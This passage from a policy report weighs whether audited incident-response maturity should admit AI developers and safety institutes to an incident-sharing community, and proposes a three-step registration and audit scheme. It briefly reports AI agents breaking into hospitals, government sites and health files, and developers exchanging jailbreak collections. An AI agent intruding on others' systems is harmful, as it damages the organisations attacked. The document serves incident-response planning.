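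Membership of FIRST would have given OpenAI a direct contact at the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which SecurityBrief US names as a member. That might have saved a day, but hardly several weeks, because any large company can contact the Australian government. It seems more likely that OpenAI spent the time establishing what the agent had done, taking legal advice or deciding what to say. A written escalation procedure helps with such delays only if it contains deadlines, which SIM3 does not require.

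A profile for AI developers could easily close this gap by extending the service level parameter to victims who have not reported anything, for example with a first warning within two working days of the developer discovering that an agent has entered their systems. The developer could keep the warning short and acknowledge in it that the investigation has barely begun. It could then measure how long its warnings took and show the figures to an auditor. FIRST's published metrics for response team services, which it extended to all five service areas in mid-2026, might provide a model.

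## Whether audited maturity should admit AI bodies to a sharing community

AI developers and AI safety institutes do not seem to have a sharing community like TF-CSIRT, whose members share sensitive incident information under agreed rules. Anyone who founds one will have to decide whom to admit. The argument for judging applicants by a SIM3-style audit has four premises.

1. Members will share sensitive information only if they have some assurance that the recipients can act on it and protect it.
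2. Criteria that an auditor can check are able to supply this assurance.
3. Suitable auditors exist.
4. The members would accept what the auditors find.

The conclusion that audited maturity should count towards admission also depends on members having no easier way to get the same assurance, such as already knowing each other.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

If maturity is a necessary condition for admission, nobody gets in without the required scores, but members can still turn down an applicant that has them. FIRST uses its 11 minimum levels this way. If maturity is sufficient, the scores alone get an applicant in.

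Neither FIRST nor the Trusted Introducer (TI) treats maturity scores as sufficient for membership, and an AI community shouldn't either. RU-CERT kept its accreditation for years and still lost the other members' willingness to share. An AI developer could likewise have approved procedures for everything while its rivals had good reason to believe it used their confidential material to improve its own products.

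Audited maturity is easier to defend as a necessary condition for admission than as a sufficient one, but the case depends on how high the threshold is. TF-CSIRT, which adopted SIM3, does not require certification for full membership. Probably fewer than a fifth of its full members are certified, so most can read sensitive material without an audit.

A high threshold would also harm a small community more than a large one. A dozen developers form 66 pairs that could share information, and excluding one developer removes 11 of them, or a sixth, while excluding one team from a directory of 500 removes only 0.4%. The developer with the weakest procedures may also be the one whose agents cause the most trouble, and excluding it would then remove the member the others most need to hear from.

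The first premise is about recipients, so it gives no reason to stop anyone from sending a warning. An AI community could therefore let every developer report incidents and set conditions only for those who want to receive other members' information.

### What existing schemes check

Several schemes already cover part of this ground. The table gives the latest known status of each.

| Scheme | Status | What somebody checks |
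|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In force among six firms since March 2025 | No published check of recipients |
| US AI information-sharing centre | Under discussion in February 2026, with no completion date | Nothing yet |
| International network of AI institutes | Active since November 2024 | AI models, in joint tests |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Large developers' compliance with the Act |
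| California AB 1405 | Signed | The auditors themselves |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work |

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the closest to a working sharing community. Its signatories, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, share information about flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Forum spent about a year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

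The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine safety or security purposes for which recipients may use shared information. It does not describe any audit of whether recipients keep to these purposes or how they store the information. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the forum's member firms have exchanged material such as collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and that this has helped them improve their security. The claim about improved security is the forum's own assessment, but the firms evidently share sensitive material without auditing each other.

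The agreement may be of little use in an emergency, though, because it covers information sharing, which is continuous and aims at prevention. The forum distinguishes this from incident response, in which the affected developer's own teams contain the damage in real time. If an AI agent were attacking the Polish hospital at night, the hospital would need incident response.

The American centre is still a plan. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). ISACs let companies, usually in one industry, exchange warnings about threats. Three agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, were to set up the new one, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 an official of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said talks were continuing and he did not know when they would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI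 info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In November *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that the White House's new task force on AI did not include CISA, which makes a quick launch seem less likely. A separate organisation at Kennedy Space Center has used the same name since autumn 2025, as AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced.

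CISA (2025) published a voluntary procedure that American companies can use to share information about AI-related security incidents and flaws. The procedure explains what the agency does with the information it receives.

Nine countries and the EU founded the international network of AI institutes. Each government chooses the body that represents it, so members do not have to show that they can handle incidents. They have mostly worked together on testing models.

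Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than USD 500 million in the preceding year. The state can fine a developer up to USD 1 million for a first violation and USD 3 million for later ones. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and publish a framework that covers cybersecurity and internal governance, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An auditor will therefore probably ask whether the developer made the required reports. It is less clear whether the auditor will also ask how quickly the developer can stop an agent.

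California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A companion law, SB 813, covers how outside organisations verify that AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 would also let a state agency investigate auditors and remove them from the registry, according to a legislative summary that CalMatters published, apparently before the governor signed the bill. This could help a sharing community rule out dishonest auditors, but an honest auditor may still know nothing about incident response.

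Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers in the White House accord: technical controls, an internal oversight team, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. The accord does not prescribe a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass after very different examinations. Mascellino (2026) stresses in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary.

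None of these schemes seems to audit incident handling as a whole. The accord comes closest, because a company has to detect an incident before it can handle it. But an auditor could follow the accord without asking whether outsiders can reach the company at night, or who would read a victim's evidence.

An audit that checks only whether a company met its legal reporting duties can miss a serious incident that the law did not require it to report. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

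A planned standards body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), might fill the gap. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA would set rules for how developers report incidents and would also qualify auditors, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report. SAFA's membership rules were still undecided.

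### How well the premises hold

The premise that recipients must be able to act on information is true. OpenAI's warning to the Australian government about the Medicare files went to a general e-mail inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A monitored contact could have shortened the 84-day delay by up to a day.

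The premise leaves out how recipients might use the information against the sender. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Even an extremely well-organised recipient could cause all three. SIM3 can show that a rival restricts access to a report about a flaw in your model, but the few people with access may include someone who plans the rival's next product. Limits on use, like those in the forum's agreement, address this better than any maturity level, provided somebody enforces them.

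Whether auditable criteria can supply the assurance depends on what the auditor examines. SIM3 scores have no proven link to better incident response, but some of the criteria that could be added for AI developers are easier to test directly. An auditor can ask the person on duty to halt a test agent and time how long it takes. The auditor can also compare the list of people allowed to open the store of hazardous findings with the record of who opened it last month. A mismatch would be strong evidence of a problem that a review of the approved policy might miss.

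This makes the second premise fairly strong for a team's ability to act but weaker for its discretion, since the access record shows who read a finding but not whom they told.

The third premise, that suitable auditors exist, is probably false today. SIM3 auditors understand incident response but may never have examined an AI agent's logs, and professional model testers may have no experience on a response team. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the AI safety community has about a year and a half from the signing of the Illinois law to build the auditing expertise the law requires. Australia plans independent tests of advanced models, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Computer Society asked how anyone would know that the testers and incident investigators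 were competent.

The number of auditors is a smaller problem. A dozen developers and ten institutes on a three-year cycle would need about seven audits a year. The TI's two published logs cover about ten and a half months and list 15 successful certifications, so seven more a year would increase its work by about 40%. That would be hard for an organisation with overdue re-certifications, but a few newly trained auditors could handle the extra audits.

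The premise that members would accept this kind of audit is the hardest to judge, because nobody has asked them to. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and shares information under the forum's agreement. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A company can evidently share information with its rivals without wanting them to set its standards. It might accept an auditor from the response team community more readily than one its competitors had approved.

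### A three-step scheme

These results favour a scheme in which the checks get stricter as the information gets more dangerous. The following version would be about the minimum. It combines the TI's separate statuses, FIRST's light entry check and the Frontier Model Forum's limits on use, which nobody has tried together.

1. **Registered.** A developer, an institute or any organisation that an AI agent might attack names a contact who is available day and night. A neutral operator checks the contact's identity and authority, as the TI does for accredited teams, and calls without warning four times a year. There is no vote. A registered body can report incidents and receive warnings that concern its own systems or models.
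2. **Admitted.** The body meets FIRST's 11 minimum levels, has an approved emergency procedure, and can halt its own agents and read their logs where it has any. A sponsor in a different line of business spends a day checking this and watches a practice run. A panel then decides. An admitted body signs an agreement on how it may use information, and can receive other members' incident reports.
3. **Audited.** One auditor who knows SIM3 and another who tests AI systems examine the body against a full profile. Neither of them has coached it. Only audited bodies can receive hazardous findings, and only if they need them for their work.

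A body must therefore pass a maturity audit before it receives the most dangerous information, but passing is never enough on its own. A body can stay at the second step permanently.

The unannounced calls are the cheapest part of the scheme and possibly the most useful. If a developer's contact answers 70% of calls at night, the chance of answering all four calls in a year is 24% (0.7 to the power of 4), so the operator will probably notice the problem within a year. An auditor who visits once every three years and reads the emergency procedure could easily miss it.

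In the hospital example, the Dutch team finds an AI agent on the rented server but can't tell whose it is. The team could send the server's internet address and the times of the connections to the operator, who could ask every registered developer to check their logs for them. The message need not mention a hospital. If the developers run a few hundred thousand agents between them, only developers with searchable logs will be able to reply within the hour, which is why the second step tests access to logs.

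The operator could also compare how quickly admitted bodies and audited bodies answer its calls. If the audited bodies were no faster after several years, the members would have reason to replace part of the audit with more practice runs.

### A developer that caused the incident

Most members of TF-CSIRT learn of incidents as victims or helpers. An AI developer may be reporting something its own agent did, which gives it reasons to report late or leave out embarrassing details. It may also want to see the victim's evidence to prepare for a lawsuit.

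The developer has to be involved, because it may be the only party able to stop the agent and read the logs. Under the scheme, it would receive the information it needs to do this, and the victim would decide whether it sees anything more. The developer's representatives would also have to withdraw from any decision about the incident, as members of the TF-CSIRT committee do when the committee votes on suspending their own team.

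This doesn't give the developer a reason to come forward. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November 2026 that AI firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. A three-step scheme can make it easy for those researchers to register and report too. For example, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce reported attempts by suspected AI agents to hack a Canadian government website about four months after the first attempt. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were, so a way to ask all developers at once would have helped.

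Beyond that, only a deadline with penalties is likely to make a developer report incidents when it prefers to stay silent. At its November meeting, the American task force discussed progress on national standards for reporting AI incidents. Australia has announced mandatory notification, but neither had produced binding rules by then.

### Rivals with a veto

An applicant passes the TI's vote only if no member objects. This works in a community where most members do not compete, but AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. Suppose each of 12 members had a 5% chance of objecting to an applicant for commercial reasons. Then 46% of applicants (1 minus 0.95 to the power of 12) would fail, even if all of them were suitable.

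The scheme avoids this at the first step by having no vote. At the second step, national CSIRTs, institutes and organisations that use AI should hold a majority on the panel, so that developers cannot outvote them. Anyone could object, but they would have to give written reasons related to how the applicant handles information.

Auditable criteria let a small developer that has passed a documented check show the panel that a rival's complaint about its security is wrong, a benefit that has little to do with trust. Without such a check, the panel would have to weigh an unknown applicant's word against a famous company's.

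The rivals could also keep competitors out by writing criteria that only large companies can meet. According to 李, some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier for developers of open models, which anyone can download. A requirement to be able to halt every copy of a model would exclude these developers completely, although they may know more than anyone about attacks on their models. The panel should therefore control the criteria as well as admissions, and should accept a way of warning downstream users in place of a power to halt.

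### Whether 66 pairs need a registry

A dozen developers can get to know each other without formal assessment. The six firms in the Frontier Model Forum form only 15 pairs, and their agreement seems to work without audits. This objection holds for a club of leading developers, and scale would be a weak reason to pay for auditing them all.

But such a club would leave out most of the people who need to talk during an incident. Adding ten institutes raises the number of pairs from 66 to 231. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA backs, had more than 120 members by August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026), and 120 members form 7,140 pairs. The alliance plans its own channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). Including victims would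 add far more pairs, since an AI agent can attack almost any organisation with a website.

Acquaintance is also between individuals. A safety researcher at one developer may have known her counterpart at another for years, but neither is likely to be on duty at three in the morning. Even the 12 developers would benefit from the first step, which requires little more from each than a phone number and somebody to answer it.

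### What institutes must tell their governments

An AI safety institute is part of a state or works closely with one, and a law may require it to pass on what it learns. Australia plans a new regulator that can impose significant penalties on developers, with the Australian AI Safety Institute as its technical adviser. A developer that told the institute about a near miss would then be disclosing it to an adviser of the regulator that could fine it.

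Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Australian announcement did not mention limits on how the government may use information from incident reports. On the same day, though, the government released and accepted the recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, which include exploring protections to support the reporting of incidents and near misses.

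The legal position in the United States is also uncertain. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December 2026. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure, but without the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

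No maturity level can solve this problem, because an institute with perfect procedures still has to obey the law. The scheme can only make the problem visible. The TI requires accredited teams to list laws that affect disclosure, and institutes could do the same, so that developers know about those laws before sending anything. A developer could then leave out names, or send the technical details to a foreign institute under a different law. The Frontier Model Forum advises that sharing should not automatically trigger a duty to report. That is reasonable for near misses, but it would not justify hiding a real break-in.

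Until the law changes, some developers will probably tell institutes less than they tell each other. This is the most serious remaining objection, because an institute may be the only member with both the expertise to understand an incident and no commercial interest in it.

### Starting without members or auditors

A new community has no accredited members to sponsor the first applicants and no auditors of its own. Trusted Introducer had the same problem in 2000 and worked around it by using an outside contractor and an interim board.

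National CSIRTs that already hold TI certificates could act as the first sponsors in an AI community, since they know what a working response team looks like and do not sell AI models. The Open CSIRT Foundation trains SIM3 auditors and could lend some, and institutes or independent testing organisations could supply the second auditor. Unless both agree, an institute should not audit a developer whose unpublished models it also tests, because the developer may fear that findings from one job will affect the other.

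A new body may be unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from IT-ISAC, an American centre for technology companies, recommended using the existing centres for warnings about AI. A developer can also apply to FIRST now and have a sponsor check its security team within months. Membership would give it contacts worldwide, but the check would cover attacks on the developer's own systems and reveal little about how its models behave.

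The borrowed auditors are unlikely to be ready before 2028, when the Illinois audits begin and more people will have experience examining AI developers. The first step can begin sooner. The Frontier Model Forum already plans to try sharing with developers outside its membership, and an operator could verify and test the contacts of 12 developers and ten institutes in a few weeks.
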